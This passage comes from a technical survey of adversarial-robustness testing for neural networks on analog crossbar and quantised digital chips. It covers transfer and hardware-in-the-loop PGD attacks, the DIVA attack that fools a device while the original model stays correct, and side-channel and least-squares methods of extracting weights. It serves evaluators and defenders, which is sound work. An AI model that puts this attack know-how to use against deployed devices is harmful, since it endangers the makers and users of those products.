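A maker who takes adversarial examples seriously will probably use adversarial training, the standard defence, which makes fresh adversarial images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, put such networks on the simulated 14% and 26% arrays. The attacker again knew the weights and not the hardware. Here are the results for a ten-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in exact arithmetic first and on the 26% array second:

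| Training | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.85% → 86.51% | 1.02% → 6.53% | about 0 → about 0 |
| Adversarial, up to 2/255 | 84.55% → 75.98% | 69.42% → 66.26% | 16.20% → 27.79% |
| Adversarial, up to 6/255 | 75.22% → 69.27% | 67.25% → 62.88% | 37.69% → 42.20% |

Adversarial training changes accuracy under attack far more than the array does. At 2/255, it raises accuracy from almost zero to nearly 70%, and the array then lowers it by a few points.

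Tao and colleagues found that the array helps an adversarially trained network only when the attack is larger than the changes used in training. Against smaller attacks, the network is already robust, so the array's errors only lower its accuracy. The rule has exceptions, such as a CIFAR-100 network trained on changes of up to 6/255. Against an 8/255 attack, it scored 20.12% in exact arithmetic and 18.21% on the 26% array. The same chip can appear to help or hurt depending on the attack sizes an evaluator picks, which is another reason to test a range.

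Adversarially trained networks also lose more accuracy when they move to analog hardware. Across all the networks tested, the 26% array lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.4 points for ordinary networks and 10.3 points for adversarially trained ones. On the 14% array, the losses were 3.4 and 6.2 points. Tao and colleagues traced the larger losses to the later layers, where the array's errors were larger relative to the signal after adversarial training.

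They then tested whether random noise would protect the network equally well. They removed the array and gave each layer's output added noise with the same average and spread as the array's errors. The gain for the ten-layer network trained up to 2/255 peaked at 4.85 points, compared with 11.59 on the simulated array. An evaluator who simulates a chip by adding noise of about the right size could therefore get its robustness quite wrong.

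Joksas and colleagues instead trained networks to tolerate faulty memory cells. They simulated a small network with 32 hidden neurons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and assumed that 10% or 20% of the cells were stuck at their lowest conductance. During training, a new random set of cells failed at every step. When attacked on faulty hardware, the resulting network remained clearly more accurate than one trained without faults. This training helped even when it assumed the wrong number of faults, and a network trained for 20% faulty cells did better on hardware with 10% than one trained for 10%.

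Part of that lead existed before any attack, because the prepared network copes better with faults in general. The test also used only one attack, FGSM. Joksas and colleagues suggest that random faults in training act like added noise, which earlier work had linked to robustness. That's plausible, but relying on it would require a test with PGD on a larger network.

### Moving attacks to quantised networks

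A network on a digital chip differs from the original model mostly by rounding. Bernhard and colleagues tested networks with 1 to 4 bits on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They made the attack images on a full-precision network with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, allowing changes of about 8 pixel levels. On CIFAR-10, these images reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 7%. For networks with both weights and activations (the values passed between layers) quantised, accuracy was 26% at 4 bits, 38% at 3 bits, 32% at 2 bits and 64% at 1 bit.

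Bernhard and colleagues call this poor transfer, but 26% accuracy is little protection for a network that normally gets 88% right. The 1-bit network did best, though it was only 79% accurate before the attack.

Bernhard and colleagues give two explanations. The first is quantisation shift, in which rounding can remove or enlarge an attacker's change. If the rounding step is 0.01, then 0.237 and 0.242 both become 0.24, and a change from one to the other disappears. But 0.244 and 0.246, which differ by only 0.002, become 0.24 and 0.25. The second explanation is that the gradients of the two networks point in different directions. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and found values fairly close to 0.

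However, Bernhard and colleagues trained each quantised network separately instead of rounding the full-precision one. Two full-precision networks trained separately would also have different gradients, and Bernhard and colleagues report no such pair for comparison. Some of the resistance they measured may therefore not come from rounding.

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) avoided this problem by rounding a trained network to 16 or 8 bits. They worked with microcontroller boards and tuned each attack until the full-precision network did worse than guessing. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Its last column shows the average change to each of an image's 3,072 colour values, calculated from the total changes they report.

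| Attack on the full-precision network | Full-precision accuracy | 16-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy | Average change, in pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.60% | 46.10% | 78.40% | 0.27 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.00% | 34.20% | 75.70% | 0.24 |
| AutoAttack | 7.10% | 8.00% | 9.80% | 0.78 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 0.00% | 0.30% | 5.60% | 1.11 |

DeepFool looks for the nearest border between classes, and AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD. Before any attack, the 8-bit network was 87.50% accurate. An evaluator would report that transferred attacks hardly affect it if they used only DeepFool, but that it fails completely if they used AutoAttack.

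The average changes may explain this. DeepFool and the $L_2$ attack change most colour values by much less than half a pixel level. If the 8-bit input has one step per pixel level, as seems likely, rounding the image would erase much of the attack before it reached the network. Saving it as an ordinary image file would do the same. The evaluator should therefore round the images first and then check that they still fool the original model.

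Costa and Pinto also blame differences in gradients. They report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision network and those of each rounded version on CIFAR-10 and on Visual Wake Words, where the task is to tell whether a picture contains a person. On a dataset of diseased coffee plants, the similarity was 0.99.

These figures are hard to reconcile with their attack results. Under PGD, the full-precision and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks had the same accuracy at every perturbation size, which would be surprising if their gradients were at right angles. On the coffee plants, where the gradients were almost perfectly aligned, the 8-bit network still classified 46.20% of the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ images correctly. They may have calculated the similarity incorrectly. Either way, it is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

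More recent results suggest that attacks transfer easily to 8-bit networks. *AERIAL* (2026) studied networks that classify recordings of brain waves. Attacks made on the full-precision version of one of them, EEGNet, reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.78%, compared with 22.57% for direct attacks. The cosine similarity was 0.998 when training had included the rounding. Accuracy under PGD on a physical Jetson board was within a quarter of a percentage point of the simulated figure. Huckelberry and colleagues also found that images made on imitations of an 8-bit network worked equally well on the microcontroller and on the full-precision model.

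An attack built on the original model can work better than one built on the device. When Costa and Pinto ran the $L_\infty$ version of the Square attack directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only to 82.30%. Images made by the same attack on the full-precision network lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.90%. Rounding had flattened the scores that the attack relies on, and using the original model avoided this problem.

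### Allowing for the rounding without having the device

An attacker without access to the device can still guess that it rounds its weights. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that an advanced attacker could build their own quantised model. Yang, Lin and colleagues developed this idea into a method in *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023).

They begin with a network with 2-bit weights and train it for one more pass through the data, alternating between 2-bit and full-precision activations. They keep alternating while making the adversarial images, so each image has to work on both versions. Against a set of CIFAR-10 networks with 1 to 8 bits, this raised the average success rate of PGD from 55.98% to 79.00% when they made the images on a ResNet-20, and from 42.47% to 81.36% with a ResNet-56. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

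Most of those targets had a different architecture from the attacker's network. The attacker with the original model usually knows the architecture, and here a preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues is more relevant. They attacked ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, with changes of up to 16 pixel levels and without the extra training:

| ResNet-18 used to make the images | 8-bit target | 5-bit target | 4-bit target | 2-bit target |
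|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| 2-bit | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

These are attack success rates. The unmodified model works best against an 8-bit device, and the 2-bit version works best against devices with 5 bits or fewer. Even the weakest combination succeeds 85% of the time, so the "poor transfer" in the earlier studies is partly due to smaller changes and weaker attacks. Making a quantised copy takes the attacker little effort, so an evaluator should attack both versions.

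Something similar might work against analog chips. The attacker could simulate many chips with different errors and look for an image that fools most of them. Roy, Tao, Joksas and their colleagues did not try this. Roy and colleagues found that simulating a single wrong array can backfire, so the attacker would probably need to simulate a wide range of arrays.

### What a pass supports

A device passes this test if it stays accurate on images that reliably defeat the original model. A pass supports only the claim that the device resists these particular attacks, at these sizes, when the attacker makes the images on this model. Anyone reporting a pass should also say whether the attacker allowed for rounding or analog errors.

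The result does not apply to other attackers. Huang and colleagues' simulated VGG-8 chips did clearly worse on attack images made with a sibling chip than on those made with the original model. A pass also does not show whether the chip resisted the attack because of its hardware, because of the retraining or because the attack was weak.

A failure is much easier to interpret. If images made with the original model defeat the device, an attacker can do the same with a downloaded file, without access to the device. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network had 9.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is enough to show that it is vulnerable.

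## Testing with the model read out from the device

An attacker who reads the weights out of a device can load them into ordinary software and attack this copy with exact gradients, as often as they like. A tester at the manufacturer can imitate this attacker, because the manufacturer already has the weights it wrote to the device. The difficulty is knowing how closely the copy behaves like the device. The copy can match a digital chip almost perfectly, but an analog chip's output depends on more than the weights, so the copy may match it poorly. Attacks on a poor copy can make the chip look safer than it is.

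### The same weights with and without an offset

For example, a single neuron might decide whether a doorbell camera reports a person. It multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the results, and reports a person if the total is at least 1.0. In the original model the weights are 0.5 and 0.3. The chip's converter reads every total 0.4 too high, so retraining lowers the weights to 0.4 and 0.1.

| Weights | Where they run | Picture of a person (inputs 2 and 1) | Empty porch (inputs 1 and 1) |
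|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Software | 1.3, person | 0.8, no person |
| Original | Chip | 1.7, person | 1.2, person (wrong) |
| Retrained | Chip | 1.3, person | 0.9, no person |
| Retrained | Software | 0.9, no person (wrong) | 0.5, no person |

The retrained weights work on the chip but fail in software. For the picture of a person, they give a total of only 0.9, and the converter on the chip adds an offset of 0.4, which takes the total past 1.0. Someone who reads out the weights doesn't get this offset, because it comes from the converter's transistors and isn't stored in any memory cell.

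The missing offset also makes attacks designed on the copy fail on the chip. Suppose a clearer picture of a person has inputs of 3 and 1, and the attacker lowers the first input to make the camera miss the person. In the copy, the total starts at 1.3 and drops below 1.0 once the first input is under 2.25. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops there. On the chip, the same altered picture still gives a total of almost 1.4, so the attacker would have to lower the first input further, to below 1.25.

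If the converter read too low instead, the attack would go further than necessary and work easily on the chip. A deep network has many offsets of both signs, and they can also change which neurons are active, so the copy's gradients may point in the wrong direction. This is probably why, in the experiment by Huang, Jiang and Yu, images made on the copy of VGG-8 did the least damage to the chip with the largest offsets.

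Before running any attacks, a tester should compare the copy's prediction with the chip's for each unaltered image, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

An attack that stops at the first wrong label returns an image unchanged if the copy already mislabels it. If the chip labels that image correctly, the score counts this as resistance. With a copy that is 75% accurate, this could affect a quarter of the test images. PGD with a fixed number of steps avoids the problem because it keeps increasing the loss even when the label is already wrong. A high confidence setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack largely avoids it too.

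### How weights could leave the chip

Weights are harder to keep secret on an analog chip than on a digital one. A digital chip can store encrypted weights and decrypt them before use, but an analog array computes with the conductances themselves, so its cells have to hold the real values. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) identifies the weight-checking circuitry as a weak point. When a chip loads a weight, it reads the cell back through a precise converter to check the conductance. An attacker would find it hard to probe one cell without damaging its neighbours because the cells are so close together, but the converter's digital output contains the same information.

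Huang, Peng and colleagues proposed per-chip retraining as a defence against copying, a year before Huang, Jiang and Yu tested it against adversarial examples. In the simulation by Huang, Peng and colleagues, VGG-8 reached about 91% accuracy on the chip it was retrained for. They assumed that a thief could read every weight and write it to other chips of the same design without error. These clones reached only 40% to 70% accuracy. The defence relies on large offsets, so they deliberately chose a type of converter that most designers would try to improve.

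Retraining hinders counterfeiters, because a cloned camera that is wrong about half the time would be hard to sell. It gives much less protection against adversarial examples, because the attacker needs only gradients similar to the target's, not an accurate product. A thief with suitable labelled images might also repair the clone by retraining it.

Their second defence shuffles the order of a layer's input channels. A key restores the order, and the chip keeps the key only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. With one layer shuffled, a random key brought accuracy below 20%. A tester of such a chip should state whether the attacker has the key. Someone who owns an authorised, working camera doesn't need to know the key, because the chip applies it on every run.

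Weights can also leak through side channels, which are physical by-products of computing such as power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emissions. Power analysis, which researchers developed to recover encryption keys, compares the measured power consumption with the consumption expected for each possible value of the secret. *Guess My Weight* (2026) summarises earlier work that recovered neural networks' activation functions from timing, and their inputs and layer types from power and electromagnetic measurements.

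For analog chips, most of the evidence comes from simulation. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) worked out the architecture of LeNet, a small image classifier, from the simulated power consumption of a chip with resistive memory, but did not recover the weights. *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (Sapui, 2026) recovered fixed weights from two kinds of analog memory, also in simulation.

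*Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such measurements on a manufactured analog chip. The attack recovers inputs rather than weights. It reconstructed a brain scan that the chip was processing, with a similarity score of up to 0.71, where 1 means identical. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) also says that tests on real hardware are needed.

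Researchers have studied digital hardware for longer, but have mostly recovered small parts of networks. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack that recovered weights from the first two layers of a network on a highly parallel accelerator, but it worked only for filters with one input and one output channel.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated power analysis of entire networks with 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. Recovering the weights exactly was very hard, even without measurement noise. The chip rounds as it adds up many products, so two neighbouring values of a weight often give the same sum. Deeper layers also receive less varied data, which makes the candidate values harder to tell apart.

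An approximate copy took far fewer measurements than an exact one. For an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, 5,000 noise-free measurements produced a copy about as accurate as the original (84.45%), whereas exact recovery could take more than 150,000. An approximate copy of VGG-11, which has eleven layers, needed 20,000 measurements, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18.

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise at a level they had estimated from an earlier physical experiment. In an attack on another trained network, they used 12.24 million measurements and recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second layer's, so they could not make a full copy.

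A partial copy can be enough for making adversarial examples, though. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered without noise and trained the rest themselves, their adversarial images transferred better than images from a surrogate trained from scratch. They suggested that integer networks may be easier to copy, but left these for future work. Many small digital chips use integers, so the poor results from copying floating-point networks offer little reassurance to the makers of those chips.

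This attacker is less likely if the weights are hard to steal, but the main test should still use the exact weights, because a thief who copies the manufacturer's files has them. To cover a thief who gets a less accurate copy, the tester can repeat the attack after adding errors to some of the weights or replacing the later layers.

### Estimating the weights in use

Reading every cell perfectly can still give the wrong weights. Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, measured a 16-by-16 array of floating-gate cells, which store a weight as electric charge. They read cells one at a time and then in pairs. In an ideal array, a pair would give the sum of its two separate readings. The real array gave less, especially when the two cells were in adjacent rows, because of electrical coupling between the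 rows. A second effect reduces the voltage across every active cell in a column as the column's total current grows.

The effective weight of a cell therefore depends on which other inputs are active, and reading the cells one by one can't reveal this. When Filippeschi and colleagues allowed for both effects, their weight estimates became twice as precise.

A better copy starts from the behaviour of the whole array. The tester applies many known inputs, measures the outputs, and looks for the weights that best explain them. Lammie and colleagues write the problem as

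$$\hat G=\underset{G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left\lVert G x_b-\tilde y_b\right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_b$ is one of $B$ inputs, $\tilde y_b$ is the output measured for it, and $G$ is a candidate table of weights. The estimate $\hat G$ is the candidate whose predictions are closest overall to the measurements. Ordinary least squares, a common variant, squares each distance before adding and is easy to solve by hand.

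Suppose one column has two cells with real values of 18.5 and 10. The measured output is 18.8 with only the first input on, 10.1 with only the second, and 28.3 with both. Least squares looks for the $g_1$ and $g_2$ that minimise

$$(g_1-18.8)^2+(g_2-10.1)^2+(g_1+g_2-28.3)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$2g_1+g_2=47.1,\qquad g_1+2g_2=38.4$$

The solution is $g_1=18.6$ and $g_2=9.9$. Both are within 0.1 of the real values, although the first cell's own reading was off by 0.3.

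Lammie and colleagues used 2,000 random inputs for each crossbar. Each output depends on 256 weights, so they had about eight measurements for each unknown weight, which helps average out the noise. They suggest that an attacker who can't choose the inputs to each crossbar could instead measure inputs and outputs during normal operation.

Their formula has no term for a converter offset. If the converter in the example read 3 too high, the same calculation would give weights of 20.6 and 11.9, and the copy would predict zero instead of 3 with both inputs off. The tester can fix this by adding the offset as a third unknown and taking a fourth measurement with both inputs off. If that measurement is 3.0, least squares gives weights of 18.5 and 9.8 and an offset of 3.15. A flash converter has a separate offset at each level, so each level would need its own correction.

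Reading the model out from the device requires a working chip and measurements of its internal signals, unlike stealing a file of weights. Lammie and colleagues used their estimated copy only to calculate gradients and took the outputs from the chip. A tester can also save time by creating the attack images with the copy alone and running only the finished images on the chip.

In *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, Shang, Jung and colleagues (2022) studied what an attacker can do with knowledge of a chip's faults. They simulated a small, adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits on resistive memory. Some simulated chips had cells stuck at an extreme value, and others had small deviations in every cell. Neither noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

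The attacker starts with a PGD image and calculates its gradient for the network with and without faults. The attacker then changes about ten more pixels, where the two gradients differ most. The faults did little to make ordinary PGD images more effective, but the fault-aware images reduced accuracy to 60.5% on chips with stuck cells and 49.4% on chips with small deviations.

These figures come from different simulated chips, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of knowing more about one chip. But the attack did become weaker when the attacker assumed the wrong kind of fault or knew the faults in only some of the layers. A tester who has measured a chip's faults should include them in the copy, but should also attack a copy without them in case the measurements are wrong. The attack could also turn a black pixel white, which left visible breaks in the pen strokes.

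### Digital devices, and attacks that the original model misses

On a digital device, the stored numbers and the rounding rules completely determine the output. A common 8-bit format stores the integers, their shared step size (the scale), and a zero point to subtract from each integer before scaling. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, the integer 35 stands for 0.02 × (35 − 10) = 0.5.

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) reports that an attacker who extracts the weights, scales and zero points from a device can rebuild the quantised model in software without losing accuracy. If this emulator also rounds the same way as the device, it gives the same answers, and its user can see every internal value. That user can do nearly everything the device's owner can, so testing with the read-out model is almost the same as testing with the device. The tester still needs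 the device to check the emulator, and should compare the outputs of the two on a few thousand images, including any resizing or cropping that the product does first.

Rounding is a staircase function, so the emulator's gradients are zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator, a standard workaround, keeps the rounding when calculating outputs but ignores it when calculating gradients.

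Hao and colleagues developed an attack called DIVA, short for "differential evasive attack", which fools the quantised model while the original model still gives the right answer. It uses PGD to increase

$$L=p_{\text{orig}}(y)-c\,p_{\text{quant}}(y)$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{quant}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label $y$. The constant $c$, normally 1, sets how much weight the attack puts on fooling the quantised model. Suppose both models start at 0.9, so that $L$ is zero. A change that lowers both to 0.2 leaves $L$ at zero, but a change that lowers the original to 0.8 and the quantised model to 0.2 raises it to 0.6. In one of their examples, the quantised model labels a pineapple as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79.2% confidence. The original model still labels it as a pineapple, with 76.1% confidence.

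The two models sometimes give different answers even without an attack. Hao and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers with their 8-bit versions. Accuracy fell by only about two points, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of the images one version was right and the other wrong. They then attacked 3,000 photographs that all the models had labelled correctly, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. An attack counted as a success only if the 8-bit model was wrong and the original was still right.

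| Attack | Models the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the quantised model | Quantised | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | Both | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | Quantised | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither | 30.3–77.2% |

An attacker who has only the quantised model trains a full-precision network to imitate it and uses this network in place of the original. Hao and colleagues did this with 12,811 photographs not used elsewhere in the experiment. An attacker with neither model has to build imitations of both.

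Hiding the attack from the original model only slightly reduces how often it fools the quantised model. PGD fools the quantised model on 98.4% to 98.7% of images, and DIVA, using both models, does so on 95.1% to 97.0%. Adversarial training makes the attack harder to hide. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, DIVA met both conditions in only 12.8% of cases, or about 21% with a better choice of $c$. The device was still easy to fool, however, as the quantised model was only about 22% accurate under attack.

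Hao and colleagues ran all these models on a server and did not try analog hardware. The attack might work on analog chips too, since per-chip retraining and analog errors also make a chip's outputs differ from those of its original model. Recurrent noise would make these differences harder to predict.

DIVA matters because companies often check suspicious images on the original model. One original can have thousands of slightly different versions on phones and cameras, and checking every version would be slow and expensive. If the original labels a DIVA image correctly, the company may conclude that there was no attack.

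A robustness test can go wrong in the same way. When testers make images on the original model, they rightly discard those that fail to fool it. If they also discard images made on the read-out model for failing to fool the original, they will throw away the successful DIVA images and overstate the device's robustness. They should instead check images made on the read-out model against that model, run all of them on the device, and report how many fool the device but not the original.

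## Testing with the chip

An attacker who holds a working chip doesn't need to rebuild its errors in software, because every run on the chip includes them. If the attacker can measure the signals inside the chip, they can calculate gradients that account for most of the errors. Otherwise, they have only the chip's answers, and must search by trial and error or use the answers to train an imitation. A tester should try attacks with gradients and attacks that use only the answers, because a chip that makes the gradients unreliable may still fail against a search.

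### Putting the chip in the loop

A hardware-in-the-loop attack is usually PGD with the chip doing half of each step:

1. Run the current image on the chip, and record the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
2. Calculate the loss from the chip's scores.
3. Work backwards through the layers in ordinary software, using the recorded values, as if the chip had multiplied exactly.
4. Change the image with an ordinary PGD step.
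5. Run the new image on the chip and repeat.

In many networks a neuron outputs zero whenever its total is negative. For a layer of such neurons, the backward calculation is

$$\nabla_x L=\hat W^{\top}\left(\nabla_a L\odot \mathbf{1}[\tilde y>0]\right)$$

where $\tilde y$ holds the totals measured on the chip, $a$ is the layer's output after negative totals become zero, and $\hat W$ holds the weights, which on an analog chip the tester has to estimate from measurements. The term $\mathbf{1}[\tilde y>0]$ is 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

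Suppose one neuron has weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and receives inputs of 1 and 2. In software its total is −0.1, so it is off and passes no gradient back. On the chip, a converter reads 0.4 too high, so the total is 0.3 and the neuron is on. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of this neuron's output, the gradient is 1.0 for the first input and −0.6 for the second. The attacker therefore raises the first input and lowers the second to increase the loss. An attacker using a software copy without the offset would get zero for both gradients.

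The backward pass is still an approximation. Voltage losses in the wires depend on all the inputs together, and the calculation leaves this out. A converter's output changes in discrete steps, so Lammie and colleagues used the straight-through estimator for operations like this one. Errors in the gradient weaken the attack, so if a chip survives it, part of the chip's score may be due to the approximation.

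Once the images are finished, the tester should also run them on several sibling chips. This takes little extra time and measures how well an attack developed on one chip would work on others, the case that Huang, Jiang and Yu simulated.

### The right hardware and the wrong hardware

Roy and colleagues ran this attack on their simulated crossbars, with 30 steps per image. The attacker always had the 26% array, the least accurate of the three, while the target could be any of them. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy. For comparison, it includes results for the attacker who knows the weights but assumes exact arithmetic.

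| Attack images made with | Limit | 7% array | 14% array | 26% array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 1/255 | 17.56% | 46.12% | 54.98% |
| 26% array in the loop | 1/255 | 43.45% | 31.78% | 28.84% |
| Exact arithmetic | 2/255 | 0.45% | 8.51% | 17.22% |
| 26% array in the loop | 2/255 | 6.98% | 2.13% | 1.87% |

When the attacker has matching hardware, accuracy on the 26% array falls from 54.98% to 28.84%. The same network in exact arithmetic is 19.64% accurate when attacked directly, so the array's advantage shrinks from 35 points to 9. On ImageNet, the advantage almost disappears, as the loop attack leaves 0.80% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for exact arithmetic.

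An attack designed on the wrong hardware can be weaker than one that ignores the hardware. Images made with the 26% array leave the 7% array with 43.45% accuracy, while images made with exact arithmetic leave it with 17.56%. Roy and colleagues make this point but give the second figure as 0.60%, which is the 7% array's result on ImageNet. The correct gap is about 26 points instead of 43.

Their conclusion that a wrong model of the crossbar is worse than none also applies only to the 7% array. Against the 14% array, the attacker with the wrong hardware does better than the one who assumes exact arithmetic. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. The 7% array computes almost exactly, so exact arithmetic is a closer match to it than the 26% array is. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can make images both ways and try each set.

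Roy and colleagues attribute the remaining 9 points to the array's errors. Some of those points may instead come from the approximate backward pass, because the attacker of the array, unlike the attacker of the exact network, did not have exact gradients. Attacking the array without using its gradients is one way to find out.

### Searching with scores

The Square attack needs only the network's scores. It tries random changes in square patches, which shrink on a fixed schedule. OnePixel changes only one pixel or a few. It starts with many candidates, each giving a position and a new colour, then combines them and keeps those that most reduce the score of the correct class.

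The Square attack had little effect on Roy and colleagues' arrays when its images were made on an exact digital version of the network. The 14% array's accuracy on those images was 73.79%. When the attacker instead queried the 14% array itself, with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 66.60%, slightly below the 67.50% of the exact network under the same attack. So the array gave no measurable protection against Square when the attacker could query it.

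Neither figure is much evidence of how accurate the array would remain under a serious attack, because Roy and colleagues allowed only 30 queries per image. With 1,000 queries and half the permitted change, Square reduced the exact network's accuracy to 9.29%. A physical chip could normally handle that many queries.

The attacker also collected the network's scores on a set of images, trained three surrogate ResNets of different depths to reproduce them, and ran PGD on all three together, with a limit of 4/255. Images made with surrogates trained on exact digital scores reduced the 26% array to 30.35% accuracy, compared with 1.27% when the surrogates were trained on the array's own scores. The Images from the second attack also reduced the 7% array to 1.95% and the 14% array to 1.45%, so it hardly mattered here that the scores came from a different array. It mattered more on CIFAR-100, where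 the 7% array kept 8.54% and the 26% array 2.17%.

This attacker almost completely defeated the array without seeing a weight or an internal signal. Surrogates trained on the exact network's scores left that network at 18.91% accuracy, so imitating the array apparently worked much better than imitating exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues don't explain this gap, but some of it may come from differences in how well the surrogates trained.

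A third way to use scores is to estimate the gradient. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) changes one pixel value at a time by a small amount $h$ in each direction and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to change, and $e_i$ picks out the $i$th pixel value. On a device that rounds, a small $h$ often leaves both scores the same, so the estimate is zero. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way for their CIFAR-10 networks, on average 70.20% of the entries were zero at full precision and 88.18% at 8 bits. ZOO cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 24.70%, but on the 8-bit network it returned every image unchanged.

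### Five platforms, one of them physical

Everything so far in this section happened in simulation or on digital networks. Lammie and colleagues used a physical analog chip, IBM's HERMES, which has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory. They put a small ResNet on it and compared five platforms on CIFAR-10:

| Platform | Accuracy, no attack | Where they made the attack images |
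|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% | Same platform |
| Network after hardware-aware training, in software | 87.80% | Same platform |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights | 86.56% | Same platform |
| Simulated analog chip | 84.85% | Same platform |
| Physical analog chip | 84.31% | Simulated analog chip |

The researchers used PGD, Square and OnePixel, and gradually increased both the number of steps and the size of the change to each image. They set the upper limits by looking at the images and stopping before the correct label changed. Under all three attacks, the original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the hardware-aware network, the digital chip and the analog chip. The simulated analog chip closely matched the physical one.

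The comparison favored the physical chip, because its attacker worked on a simulation while the attackers of the other platforms worked on their actual targets. The digital chip existed only in software.

Lammie and colleagues compared attack success rates to stop the analog chip's lower accuracy from distorting the ranking. They checked this measure on a software network at several stages of training. As the network's accuracy rose from 64% to 88%, PGD's success rate stayed between 85% and 87%, and OnePixel's between 64% and 66%. This suggests that the measure is little affected by inaccuracy due to limited training, but the check didn't cover networks that lose accuracy to noise.

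### Attacking through the physical chip

They then removed the chip's advantage by running PGD and OnePixel with the physical chip in the loop. This was slow, so they used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, instead of all 10,000. Their own software could read every layer's inputs and outputs from the chip, so they needed no probes.

Images made on the chip fooled the chip more often than images made on its simulation did. Even so, the chip resisted these attacks better than the simulated digital chip resisted attacks on itself. Lammie and colleagues show both results as curves without giving the numbers, so it's hard to say how much an attacker gains by having the chip or how much protection remains.

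This is the best evidence that analog hardware can resist an attacker who holds the target chip, but it comes from one chip, one small network and two attacks. The method, as described, doesn't repeat each run to average out the noise, which a patient attacker would do. The remaining protection may therefore be partly due to the limits of the attack.

Lammie and colleagues also argue that images made on one analog chip are specific to that chip and so would not be useful for attacking many devices. They did not try the images on a second chip, and their other results are evidence against this. Images made on a simulation, which has its own random programming errors, did fool the physical chip, though less often. Another chip of the same design should resemble the target at least as closely as a simulation does. Without a test on several chips, a maker shouldn't assume that an attack will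 work only on the chip it was made on.

### Which errors protect the chip

To find the source of the resistance, Lammie and colleagues went back to the simulated chip and gave it one kind of random error at a time. The error was either in the weights or in each column's output, and it either stayed fixed or changed at every run. In each of the four versions, they adjusted the size of the error until accuracy had dropped by 5 points.

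Output noise gave more protection than weight noise. Lammie and colleagues think this is because the effect of a weight error depends on the input it multiplies, whereas output noise is the same size for every input. They conclude that dependence on the input matters and that the location of the noise hardly does. But all their weight noise depended on the input and none of their output noise did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of input dependence from the effect of location.

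PGD's average success rate was the same whether the errors were fixed or changing. This is surprising, because someone attacking a single chip can learn its fixed errors. Lammie and colleagues don't state whether they tested the finished images with the same fixed errors that were present during the attack. If they drew new errors for each test, they measured how well the attack transfers to a sibling chip, and the result would be weak evidence about an attacker who holds the target chip.

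Larger noise gave more protection. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 points helped much less than the chip's own mixture of errors, which lowered it by about 4. To match the chip's protection, weight noise had to lower accuracy by about 5 points. Rounding and the other predictable errors added almost no protection. Lammie and colleagues expect the chip's resistance to shrink as manufacturers make the memory more precise, and suggest that designers could add output noise on purpose.

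They also simulated drift. The simulated chip's accuracy was 87.06% immediately after programming, 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. The same simulation has an accuracy of 84.85% in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Attacks tended to succeed less often as the chip aged, with the largest change on the first day.

The attack success rate can make an old chip look safer than it is, because it counts only images that the chip classifies correctly before the attack. After a week of drift, the chip classifies fewer images correctly. Those that remain are probably the ones furthest from a border between classes, which are also the hardest to attack. A tester should therefore also report accuracy under attack.

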